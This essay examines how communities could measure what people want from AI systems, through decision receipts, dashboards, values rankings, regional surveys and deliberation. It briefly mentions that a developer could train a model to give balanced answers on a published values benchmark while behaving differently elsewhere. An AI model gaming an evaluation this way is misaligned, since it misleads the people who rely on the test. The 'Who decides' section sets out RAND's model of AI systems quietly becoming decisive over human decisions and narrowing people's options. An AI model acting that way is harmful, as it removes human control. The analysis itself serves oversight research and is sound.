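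Gupta proposes giving each delegated choice a "decision receipt". It would separate what the agent did, what the person told it, what it inferred, and what the person later confirmed. This would preserve more information about what people want without requiring a complete profile. In a follow-up to the experiment with invented customers, Gupta had the models report each customer's most important preference. These reports settled three of nine comparisons, whereas the purchases alone had settled none. A simple program that copied the preferences from the customer's instructions settled seven. Much of the information missing from the purchase log had been in the instructions.

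In the town's vote, a receipt could show that a resident asked for a late train and that the AI took this as support for rail. The resident could read it before the vote counted and correct the inference if they would rather have a night bus. A receipt for one of the 400 who accept any advice might show no stated preference, which would be more useful to the council than another vote for rail.

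## What could public dashboards show, and would they help?

A decision receipt lets a resident check one choice. To learn what the whole town wants, somebody has to add up the receipts and publish the totals. The totals could go on a public dashboard, which displays regularly updated measurements.

In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that AI systems should have visual instruments, as most complicated devices do, because text alone isn't enough. They describe the first version of the essay, *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), as speculative. It assumes that neural networks contain models of the world that people can interpret, and discusses what a display of those models might include, such as how the system represents itself and its user. The display might show that a chatbot has mistaken an experienced doctor for a worried patient.

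Instruments like these would help one person use one system. A dashboard for a whole community would have to cover many people's decisions. It could show what people want, what AI systems favour, or who makes the decisions.

### What people want

The Netherlands already has a dashboard of public opinion about AI. *AlgoSoc AI Opinion Monitor*, by Votta and de León, presents the results of five waves of a panel survey, from March 2024 to May 2026, with about 4,000 people in each. The questions cover algorithms and public values in health, justice and the media. In a random sample of that size, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. A change between two separate samples must exceed about 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

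Repeating the survey shows whether attitudes change as AI spreads. But the monitor measures what people think of AI, not what they would want an AI to do for them. A Dutch court could learn from it whether the public accepts algorithms in the justice system, but not how much weight the public would give to a defendant's age.

Longer answers can reveal more than ratings. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Many people expressed both at once, which a survey asking only whether they were for or against AI would have missed. A lawyer in Israel saves time by having AI review contracts but wonders, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" But the interviews covered only people who already used Claude, and IDinsight's *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*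 argues that starting with the least connected people would be fairer.

A dashboard could also record why people prefer something. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built CoVal, a dataset for OpenAI that pairs contested questions with written criteria for judging the answers. Other people can inspect these criteria, and scores based on them predicted how people ranked answers outside the data used to build them. In the town, such a record could distinguish residents who want rail because it is quiet from those who want it to reach the hospital.

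Somebody still has to condense thousands of reasons into something people can read, and the town might use an AI to do it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that the result would be much harder to check than a vote. In a vote, people decide how to express their preference, and each person counts once. An AI that summarises comments gives them weights that nobody can easily see. Residents could ask it to trace its summary back to individual comments, but language models can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. A cautious town would publish the comments and a simple count beside any summary.

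### What AI systems favour

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries by how much leading AI models favour them. The Center for AI Safety publishes the dashboard along with the prompts and data, so that others can repeat the tests. The models shown are Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

The researchers give a model two names and make it choose one. For countries, they ask whose growing influence it would welcome more, and which it trusts more to be a force for good. They ask each question twice with the names in opposite orders, so a model that always picks the first name favours neither. They then use the mathematics behind chess ratings to turn the choices into a single ranking. With a lead of 100 points, the higher-ranked name is expected to be picked about 64 per cent of the time, and with 400 points, about 91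 per cent.

These scores show how consistently a model prefers something, not how strongly. If a model leans only slightly towards Norway over Sweden but does so every time, Norway gets a large lead. The scores also leave out refusals. If a model refuses to answer 90 of 100 questions about a politician and picks the politician in 8 of the other 10, the ranking still counts this as strong support.

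The method builds on work by Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges that interpretation. Using a four-point scale with no neutral option, it also found unequal preferences between countries, but adding a neutral option changed the results greatly.

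Other models often avoid choosing when given the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test in which 24 language models could answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A model can also choose an option in protest. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing. In its written reasoning, Claude objected to the limited options and said that its choice was not a real recommendation.

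Forced-choice questions are still useful because they show which way an AI leans when it has to decide, as it does when dividing a budget or shortlisting job applicants. But a model's answer about which country is more trustworthy may not predict how it would treat a visa application from that country.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, a dashboard from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closer to real decisions by giving models foreign-policy scenarios. In scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to use force about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for a Llama model. Both models are now old, but the same format could be used to test newer ones. A government that knew of such a difference could at least ask why the model advising it chose force so often.

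### Who decides

A town may know what its residents want and what its AI favours without knowing which of them determines the outcome. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to track this. Its model draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing with each other, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members.

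For example, in a town committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can decide a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. Suppose the town gradually replaces members with AI systems that can vote.

| Committee | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
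| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. In this example, the minimal size stays at three throughout, so it gives no warning. A change in membership is visible early, because the first AI member reduces the number of all-human minimal coalitions from ten to four. After the third replacement, the AI systems can decide without any human. If they are copies of one model and always agree, they will determine every outcome.

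In the model, people can lose influence in three ways: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems choose which options people see. The last is easy to miss. Suppose five councillors vote on every budget, but an AI has already cut twenty possible budgets to two. All ten possible three-member majorities are still made up of humans, but none of them can choose any of the other eighteen budgets. The town would notice this only if it recorded the options that never reached the vote.

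In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. According to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, people might experience the change as a convenience, and "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when they lose control. Moon and Boudreaux therefore advise governments and organisations to track, over many years, how far decisive coalitions include humans. They also suggest considering a minimum level of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. Organisations should also check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require people who still have the expertise.

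Researchers can use the model to count something definite, but real institutions are harder to describe than a committee. In the town's fifth year, the AI system moves money by itself, while the council keeps the legal right to switch it off. The council is still decisive on paper, but it may not be in practice if no councillor would dare to use that right or know what to do afterwards.

A UK parliamentary committee made a similar point in September 2026, when it said that a person's presence alone does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The reviewer also needs enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A dashboard that counted every human signature as a human decision would miss the cases it was meant to reveal, in which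 people sign off on decisions without meaningful involvement.

### Using more AI without losing control

Other proposals track how widely people use AI. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by Kulveit and colleagues' work, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. Such figures are easier to obtain than a list of decisive coalitions, but they can be misleading. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that they don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone had AI write all their code, for example, AI use would be very high, but people might be able to build what they wanted for the first time.

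A reader's reply to that post compares a good tool to a piano, which lets a composer create music that the voice alone could not. The post contrasts artists who realise a particular vision with people who prompt an AI and choose from its output. Both groups would appear in usage figures as artists who use AI. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask what they wanted to make and how close they came.

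The post suggests adding interviews to usage figures and testing whether people can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending human overseers examples they ought to flag, to see whether they do. In the town, an auditor could slip a few deliberately bad recommendations into the council's queue and withdraw them before they took effect. If the councillors caught most of them, heavy use of AI would be less worrying. But another reply points out that such tests mainly detect failures that are easy to imagine. An official may also spot an error and say nothing for fear of being held liable.

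### A dashboard for the town

The town could combine these measurements on a page that residents can read in a few minutes. The figures here are invented and cover only one of the town's trade-offs.

| Line on the dashboard | This quarter |
|---|---|
| What residents say | To keep a village's only train, the typical resident would accept 600 minutes of extra travel time a day, added up across the town |
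| What the AI system acts on | It keeps the train only if this costs less than 150 minutes a day |
| The gap | Residents value the train about four times as highly as the system does |
| Uncertainty | Residents: 450 to 800 minutes. System: 120 to 200 minutes. Gap: roughly two to seven times |
| Recommendations the council overruled | 3 of 40, with its reasons |
| Deliberate errors the council caught | 4 of 10 |

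To fill in the first line, the town would ask residents to choose between concrete budgets without an AI's advice. The second line is harder to fill in, since the system may have no setting for the value of a train. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, describe a way to estimate such values. They ask a language model to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes and to make choices, then calculate which values for those outcomes would best explain its choices.

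Suppose a repair always costs the same and always prevents a closure. The system orders repairs to the bridge when it thinks the chance of closure is above 10 per cent, but repairs to the village railway only when the chance is above 50 per cent. It therefore acts as if closing the bridge would cost ten times as much as a repair, and closing the railway only twice as much. Residents can dispute those figures without knowing anything about neural networks. The estimates are useful only if the system chooses consistently and reports the probabilities it actually relies on. Researchers can at least test its consistency by checking new choices against the estimated costs.

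The last two lines are easier to interpret together. If the council overrules only 3 of 40 recommendations, the other 37 may be excellent, or the council may have accepted them without reading them. The deliberate errors help distinguish these cases, but ten are too few for a precise estimate. A council that catches 4 of 10 could have a true detection rate of about 17 to 69 per cent, so the town should combine the results from several quarters.

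The "typical resident" in the first line also hides disagreement. People in the villages might accept 2,000 minutes of extra travel to keep the train, while people in the centre might accept only 200. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that cities report groups separately instead of averaging them by default. Cities would also keep a public register that separates matters on which they can agree a standard from those still in dispute, and would log the remaining disagreements.

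The proposal draws on work with community organisations in Montréal. Interviews with 28 people produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street inclusive, which the researchers grouped into accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated photographs of streets, and the researchers trained a model on the ratings to score 45,000 more images. Ratings for practicality and aesthetics were almost unrelated, so a single score for each street would have depended on a hidden decision about which mattered more.

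The model predicted held-out ratings well, but that only shows it could reproduce the original raters' scores. It gives separate scores for six groups of residents, and with twelve raters, each group's score is based on very few people. Photographs also can't show whether people face harassment on a street. A map of 45,000 scores looks far more authoritative than twelve people's opinions of some photographs, which is a reason to print the number of raters beside the map.

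### How a dashboard can mislead

When an organisation rewards or punishes people according to a measurement, they have a reason to improve the measurement instead of what it stands for. France's tax on windows, for example, led people to build houses with fewer windows. If the town judged its AI system by how many villages had a train, the system could run one train to each village at 5.40 in the morning. The dashboard would no longer show a gap, even though the villagers would have no train home from work.

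Dashboards of what AI systems favour have a similar weakness. The Center for AI Safety publishes its exact questions, which lets other researchers check the results. But a developer could train a model to give balanced answers to those questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers could hold back some questions until after each test, but outsiders would have to trust them until the questions were published.

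A summary can also leave out doubt. In another part of the Montréal project, residents compared images that an AI image generator made before and after the researchers tuned it to local preferences. The tuned version won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which people chose one of the images, but they chose neither in 52 per cent of the 2,100 comparisons, so it won only about a third of the total. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a finding because they show where a picture isn't enough to settle the question or where people's values conflict.

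Zhu and colleagues give an example of a similar failure, in which a community is choosing between energy schemes and the public display leaves out uncertainty that the technical account includes. After the display was corrected, they would test whether people had understood the uncertainty it left out.

Even without any uncertainty, how someone combines the data can reverse the trend a chart shows. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports that two people who asked ChatGPT to make charts saw opposite trends because it had averaged the yearly values for one and totalled them for the other. The same could happen with the town's trains. If 100 trains a day run 6 minutes late on average, and a year later 150 trains run 5 minutes late, an accurate chart could show the average delay falling from 6 minutes to 5 or the total rising from 600 minutes to 750. The paper recommends stating such choices next to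 the chart, but warns that beginners may miss the important ones if a display lists every choice.

More explanation doesn't always help. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, modelled on a commercial product. Each manager then saw a second version with one kind of explanation added: a list of the features that mattered most, "what if?" examples of what would change the result, or a description of the system's general ranking criteria. After each version, the managers judged five factual statements as true, false or impossible to tell. The table shows how many they got right on average, without and with the explanation.

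| Managers' knowledge of AI, as they rated it | Important features | "What if?" examples | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70, then 2.48 | 2.93, then 2.36 | 2.73, then 2.17 |
| Medium | 2.75, then 2.95 | 2.59, then 2.32 | 2.68, then 2.20 |
| High | 1.98, then 3.35 | 2.29, then 2.55 | 2.48, then 2.04 |

Someone guessing would get about 1.7 right, so the managers did not understand even the plain dashboard very well. The ranking criteria lowered scores in all three groups, and the "what if?" examples lowered them among managers who knew least about AI. The only clear improvement was among managers who rated their knowledge highly and saw the important features. Yet all three explanations raised the managers' average rating of the dashboard across qualities such as how trustworthy and easy to understand it seemed.

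Everyone saw the plain version first, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. Tiredness can't easily explain why the criteria did worse than the list of features, because Kalff and Simbeck assigned the explanations at random. The large improvement is less certain, since that group started with an unusually low score. The study tested hiring managers rather than the public, but residents may also say that a dashboard is clear when they have misread it, so the town's officials should test what people learn from it as well as whether they like it.

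AI also makes it easy to give every resident a personal dashboard, which might be simpler to read. One person interviewed for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) worried about a "death of a thousand dashboards", with so many that nobody could use them. Others feared that people viewing the same data through different displays would lose a shared view of the facts. If one resident's page shows average delays and another's shows total delays, they may argue about whether the trains are improving without realising they are using different measures. The town could allow personal versions but keep one common page, with fixed definitions, for public debate.

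### When somebody has to respond

A dashboard won't change a budget if officials can ignore it, even if everyone understands it. Dai argues in *Who is the public?* (2026) that people have important things to say about their experience of AI, that decision-makers rarely listen, and that measurements can influence decisions. Evaluations built on public feedback could therefore give people more influence, but only if someone with power has a reason to pay attention to the results.

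In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,040 people around the world, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. If people expect officials to ignore the results, they have little reason to answer the town's questions carefully, and careless answers will make the dashboard less accurate.

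Mushkani proposes tying measurements to consequences. A cluster of complaints, or evidence that an AI system is being used beyond its approved purpose, could trigger a pause. Residents would sit on permanent panels that could recommend pausing or changing a system, and council committees would decide whether to approve wider uses. Residents could also appeal through an independent body.

The town could adopt a rule that if even the lowest plausible estimate of the gap is above two for two quarters in a row, the system must stop moving money until the council has debated the matter and published its reasons. In the invented quarter, the lowest estimate is 450 divided by 200, or 2.25, so a similar result the next quarter would force a debate. The council might then decide that the residents are wrong and keep the system's figure, but it would have to defend that choice in public, which it has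 not done since the second year.

Using the lowest estimate prevents a debate over what may be only a sampling error, but it also lets officials avoid a debate by surveying fewer people. A smaller sample would widen the range of uncertainty, so the lowest estimate could fall below two even if residents' views had not changed. The rule would therefore have to set a minimum sample size, and someone other than the council or the system's vendor would have to run the survey.

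## Why measure preferences region by region, and how?

Suppose a whole country lets an AI system choose between building railways and roads. The country has two regions. Region A has 800,000 people, and 70 per cent of them want rail. Region B has 200,000 people, and only 20 per cent of them want rail. If the system builds railways everywhere, 600,000 of the million people, or 60 per cent, get what they want. If it builds railways in A and roads in B, 720,000 people, or 72 per cent, get what they want.

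The extra 12 points all come from region B, where 160,000 people now get their way instead of 40,000. If 55 per cent of people in B had wanted rail, separate choices would have gained nothing, because both regions would have chosen rail. For a yes-or-no decision, regional figures matter only where a regional majority disagrees with the national one. Separate choices also let each region see how the other's choice turned out, which nobody could do if the whole country had built railways.

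### What a regional majority leaves out

A count of supporters doesn't measure how much they care. Perhaps building roads would benefit each of the 160,000 people in B who want them by 1 unit, but harm each of the 40,000 who want rail by 10 units because they can't drive. The total gain would then be 160,000 and the total loss 400,000. Asking people only "rail or roads?" can't reveal this. Asking what they would give up for either might, although comparing one person's loss with another's is difficult even with good answers.

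Regional choices also leave minorities without what they want. The 240,000 people in A who want roads, more than the whole population of B, gain nothing from separate choices. The 40,000 people in B who want rail lose the railway that a national choice would have given them. Smaller districts would suit more people, but only up to a point, since a railway can't stop at the edge of one village and start again at the next.

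Many projects also cross borders. If A's new rail line was meant to reach a port on the far side of B, B's choice of roads leaves A with a line that ends at the boundary. People in A could fairly ask for a say in B's decision, and people in B could ask A to pay for the track. Good figures on each region's preferences would help them bargain, but wouldn't determine who should decide.

### From 50 answers to a regional estimate

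A random survey of 250 people in this country would include about 50 from region B. To find the margin of error, researchers multiply the share who want rail by the share who don't, divide by the number of respondents, take the square root and roughly double it. In B, where 20 per cent want rail, the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 is about 0.057, so the margin is about 11 percentage points, and the survey could easily put support at 10 per cent or at 30. For the 200 respondents in A, the margin is about 6 points.

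The size of the region hardly affects this calculation, so a small region needs as many interviews as a large one. Halving B's margin would take 200 interviews there instead of 50. *South Africans endorse open trade and greater African voice in international affairs* (2025) is based on Afrobarometer's face-to-face interviews with 1,600 adults, which give a national margin of 2.5 points. If Afrobarometer had divided those interviews equally among the nine provinces, each province would have had about 178 interviews and a margin of about 7 points.

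A company with enough money can interview more people. For its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) collected answers from 51,993 Americans in 52 samples, one each for the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It then weighted the answers, so if a state's sample had too few young men, for example, each young man's answer counted for more. Weighting corrects an unbalanced sample but makes the result less certain, because it depends more on a few people's answers. The smallest sample, Alaska's, had 232 people. Wyoming's must have had at least as many, yet its margin of error of 9.1 points is what a simple random sample of about 116 people would give.

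Researchers who can't afford more interviews often use multilevel regression with poststratification, which uses answers from similar regions to improve the estimate for a region with few respondents. The method needs many regions, so suppose B is one of thirty. The researchers first use everyone's answers to estimate how support for rail depends on characteristics such as owning a car, and how much it still varies between regions after accounting for those characteristics. They then estimate each region's support by balancing its own answers against what similar regions would lead them to expect.

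For example, 30 per cent of B's 50 respondents might happen to want rail, while support in similar rural regions is around 20 per cent and typically varies by about 5 points from region to region. B's sample is typically wrong by about 6 points. The two sources are about equally reliable, so the model gives B's answers slightly less than half the weight and estimates support at about 24 per cent. The margin of error falls from 11 points to 7 or 8. If B had 1,000 respondents, the model would rely almost entirely on them.

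Poststratification then adjusts for who lives in the region. In B, for example, 10 per cent of drivers might want rail, compared with 35 per cent of people without a car. If the census shows that 60 per cent of the region's adults drive, the estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35, or 20 per cent. Without this adjustment, a sample in which 80 per cent of people drove would have suggested 15 per cent.

This method can mislead when a region's preferences differ from those of otherwise similar regions. Perhaps B has a much-loved old railway, and 45 per cent of its people want more rail. Even if the survey found 45 per cent among its 50 respondents, the model would lower the estimate to about 30 per cent because people in other rural regions dislike rail. The method is therefore least accurate for unusual regions, which are the main reason for measuring regions separately. It also can't adjust for anything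 the census doesn't record, such as how often people use AI.

### Do people in different places want different things from AI?

In the United States, location made little difference to most of the answers that Anthropic collected. In every state, the most common fear was that AI would take jobs, and the share of people who held it ranged from 57 per cent in Mississippi to 71 per cent in Iowa. A majority everywhere wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, from 63 per cent in Hawaii to 81 per cent in the District of Columbia, so 52 separate decisions on that question would have matched a single national one. Some of the spread between states is due to chance, since the highest and lowest of 52 samples would differ by several points even if people everywhere held the same views.

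Experience with AI mattered about as much as location. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about jobs, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use it at all. The second most common fear was that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, which worried 56 per cent of Americans. About a fifth of those who had this worry said that losing AI tomorrow would disrupt them significantly, compared with about a third of those who didn't. People who depend on AI may worry less because they have learned that it does them no harm, or because they haven't noticed the harm, and it isn't possible to tell which from the survey.

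Countries seem to differ more than American states do. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Feature | United States | Germany |
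|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans gave every feature a higher score, though the last difference is too small to be clear. They may want the features more, or they may be freer with high scores. The researchers also recruited the two groups through different survey companies, whose members may differ in other ways. Comparing how the features rank within each country avoids some of these problems. The rankings differ only slightly, with accuracy first in the United States and safety narrowly first in Germany. But nobody had to choose between the features, so we can't tell from the scores how much accuracy Germans would give up for safety.

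Some of the gap may also be temporary. Germans who used AI more gave answers closer to those of Americans. If experience with AI caused this, which a single survey can't establish, the two countries' answers may become more alike as more Germans use AI.

Open questions can reveal disagreements that a rating scale hides. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short answers from people in 75 countries who imagined telling an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to cite experts, some wanted it to present all sides and let them decide, and some wanted it to tell unpopular truths. An AI that always deferred to expert consensus would satisfy only the first group.

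People disagreed on other questions. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Without prompting, 18 per cent of all respondents objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence them, and some asked it to "leave the decision to the human". People don't always choose what they ask for. In 50 conversations that the researchers checked, two people picked the answer with the most factual errors.

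Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people in German-speaking Europe were about 21 percentage points more likely than others to ask for caution, and that Latin Americans were about 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers present these patterns as ideas to test, since they tried many comparisons and some would look striking by chance. All the respondents were online workers who spoke English, and few came from poorer countries. Two people who read the same answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed.

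The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's set of 80,508 interviews with Claude users. In East Asia, 18 per cent of users worried that AI would weaken people's thinking. Surveillance worried 7 per cent of users there and 17 per cent in Western Europe. About 24 per cent of users in sub-Saharan Africa viewed AI negatively, compared with 36 per cent in Western Europe. People in poorer regions more often hoped that AI would help them start a business or learn, while North Americans more often wanted it to organise their lives.

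IDinsight's objection that the study covered only existing users matters most for these regional comparisons. About 23,000 interviewees lived in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The University of Cape Town's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people. The third of South Africans who had never heard of AI could not have taken part in a study like Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's African users may be unusually keen on new technology.

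Interviewing more users would not correct this. If a tenth of a region's people use Claude, and 80 per cent of them want AI tutors in schools compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, the true figure for the region is 44 per cent. A survey of users would put it at about 80 per cent, and a larger survey would make that wrong figure seem more certain.

Every two months, the Collective Intelligence Project consults people in more than 70 countries about AI through its Global Dialogues, which aren't limited to the users of one product. Agnew, its research director, reports that 37 per cent think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. About 57 per cent trust AI chatbots, but only 35 per cent trust the companies that make them. These figures are useful worldwide, but about 1,000 people answered some of the questions, or roughly 15 per country. That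 would give a margin of error of about 25 points for a single country.

Afrobarometer has the kind of sample these studies lack. It plans to interview randomly chosen adults face to face in up to 40 African countries in 2026 and 2027, covering almost 80 per cent of the continent's population (Afrobarometer, 2026). The new subjects it announced include financial inclusion and populism, but not AI. *Connected and Concerned* (Asunka and English) describes Afrobarometer's recent technology questions, which cover internet use, security and privacy. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) include questions about AI, such as how often people use it and how they think it affects jobs. Adding a few questions that offer a choice between concrete options to either survey would cost far less than starting a new one, and would reach people who have never used a chatbot.

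### One AI for everyone, or one for each region?

An AI system that learns from what people think also influences what they think next. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and compares a single global AI with several local ones. The paper studies knowledge, so everyone in the model is trying to estimate something that has a true answer.

Imagine people in the two regions are estimating how many passengers a day a new line would carry. People in A start with an average estimate of 10,000, and people in B with 20,000. If everyone is equally well informed, the best estimate is the average across all million people, 12,000. In each round of the model, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of people they listen to, who mostly live in their own region. Suppose people in A give 96 per cent of the weight to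 their own region, and people in B give 60 per cent to theirs. Everyone eventually agrees on about 10,900, because region A has 91 per cent of the influence with only 80 per cent of the people.

The model can also include an AI. In each round, the AI moves its estimate towards a weighted average of people's beliefs, and people mix its estimate into theirs. The table shows the result if people take half of their view from the AI in each round and the AI keeps half of its previous estimate. The figures are invented, but the results follow from the model's equations.

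| Share of the AI's training data from region A | Estimate on which everyone agrees |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10,900 |
| 95% | 10,600 |
| 80% | 11,700 |
| 30% | 15,100 |
| Best possible estimate | 12,000 |

The AI helps if its data match the population. If A's people dominate the data because they write more online, the AI makes the existing imbalance worse. If its developers deliberately favour B too much, its estimate leans too far towards B.

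Even when the data match the population, the AI can make the result worse. Suppose people in A take only 1 per cent of their view from the AI in each round, while people in B take 90 per cent. If the AI keeps only a tenth of its previous estimate each time, everyone ends up at about 10,770, which is worse than having no AI. People in B repeat what the AI told them, the AI learns from them again, and what they originally knew disappears. If the AI updates slowly, keeping nine-tenths of its estimate, the result is about 11,160, which is better than having no AI.

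Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Developers rarely know exactly who listens to whom or how much each region relies on AI, so they need a mix of training data that helps in every plausible case. Such mixes exist when the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none exist when it updates too quickly.

They then suppose that each region knows about a different subject. People in B might know from experience that snow closes the mountain roads 20 days a year, while people in A know nothing about it and start with an estimate of zero. In each round, people in A take 20 per cent of their view from an AI and people in B take half. A global AI that draws 80 per cent of its data from A leads everyone to believe that the roads close about 2.6 days a year. A local AI trained only on people in B leads them to an estimate of about 12.3 days, compared with 1.8 without any AI.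 In the model, local AI systems improve knowledge of every subject, and replacing them with one global system makes knowledge of at least one subject worse.

Two assumptions favor the local systems. The first is that people who know nothing about snow behave as if they had evidence that there is none, whereas real people can say that they don't know. The second is that the global AI must keep each region's weight the same across subjects. Developers may be able to build a single large system that learns to rely on B about snow and A about crowded trains, which would avoid much of the problem.

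The result applies only partly to preferences. If people in A want rail and people in B want roads, neither group has made an error that averaging could correct. In the model, everyone ends up agreeing, and the only question is whether they agree on the right number. With preferences, agreement could itself be a loss, because people in B might come to want what a national AI has told them most people want.

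However, the number of people in B who want roads is a fact, and people in B have the best evidence about it. An AI that learns mostly from A could get that number wrong for the same reason it gets the snow wrong. The loop also works much the same way for preferences as for knowledge. The town, for example, appeared to want rail because its app had recommended it. Separate regional records can keep one region's data from outweighing another's, but a local AI can still influence the people it learns from.

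### Counting views or helping people form them

Even a perfect sample of region B may record views that people formed in the few seconds after hearing the question. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson argues that polls record opinion only at one moment, and that people's opinions of a new technology may change quickly as they learn about it, though their underlying values change more slowly. He therefore wants more deliberation, in which people learn about a subject, discuss it with others and work out their priorities before anyone records them.

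Nelson builds on the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's idea of public values, which are goals that nearly everyone in a society accepts. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, over 90 per cent supported principles such as freedom of speech and physical safety. But Nelson points out that although everyone supports fairness in the abstract, people disagree strongly about what is fair in practice.

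An OpenAI-funded project inspired by Taiwan's experience with online democracy ran into the same difficulty. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how about 1,000 people discussed the governance of AI. Most used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. One group of 528 people from many countries was asked broadly about priorities and reached at least 70 per cent agreement on 307 of 389 statements. Many of these were easy to accept, such as the statement that AI needs rules to make its use transparent.

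Agreement fell when the organisers asked a more specific question, whether an AI's answers about subjects such as women's rights should depend on local culture. A group of 212 people in Taiwan reached 70 per cent agreement on 43 of 75 statements, while an international youth group of 327 did so on only 2 of 51. The groups also differed, so the change of question may not explain the whole drop.

The youth group's votes suggest how far people want AI to vary by region. About 58 per cent of those who took a side agreed that AI in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions. But only 28 per cent thought it should follow a country's laws even if those laws don't respect human rights, and 21 per cent wanted its answers on women's rights to vary by country. So even people who generally like local variation may want some minority protections that no regional majority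 can remove.

In Taiwan, about 40 people also met in person. Most agreed that users should be able to switch between kinds of answers, though they still disagreed about whether the AI should adapt to local views automatically. That compromise would have been hard to find with a yes-or-no poll. Devine and colleagues also noticed that the discussion narrowed to fewer points, but they don't compare people's views before and after the meeting, so it isn't clear whether anyone changed their mind or whether any change lasted.

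Deliberation has a sampling problem of its own. People in the international group had chosen to take part, about half of them worked in or around AI, and about half lived in the United Kingdom. Even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. After a day discussing trains, participants also no longer represent neighbours who haven't done so, and their conclusions are evidence of what people in the region might think after a similar discussion.

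Region B could use both methods. Researchers could poll 800 randomly chosen people, invite a random half of them to a weekend of discussion, and poll everyone again a month later. If the two halves still agreed, the cheaper poll would have been enough. If they differed, the council would know which views depended on information that most residents didn't have. Many invitees would decline, so the researchers would have to compare everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. Otherwise, the result would mostly reflect differences between people who like meetings and people who don't.

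### Who draws the regions?

Whoever draws the regional boundaries can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same. If an official moved 400,000 people, 70 per cent of whom wanted rail, from region A to region B, then 320,000 of the enlarged region B's 600,000 people, or 53 per cent, would want rail. Both regions would choose rail, and the 160,000 people in the old region B who wanted roads would lose again. The official could defend the new boundary as an ordinary administrative reform.

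Existing boundaries are harder to manipulate because they were drawn before the question arose, but they may not separate the people who disagree most. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, after adjusting for other characteristics, while Americans rated it only about a quarter of a point higher than Germans did. An AI company that made one version for each country would have separated Americans from Germans, who differed less than women and men did.

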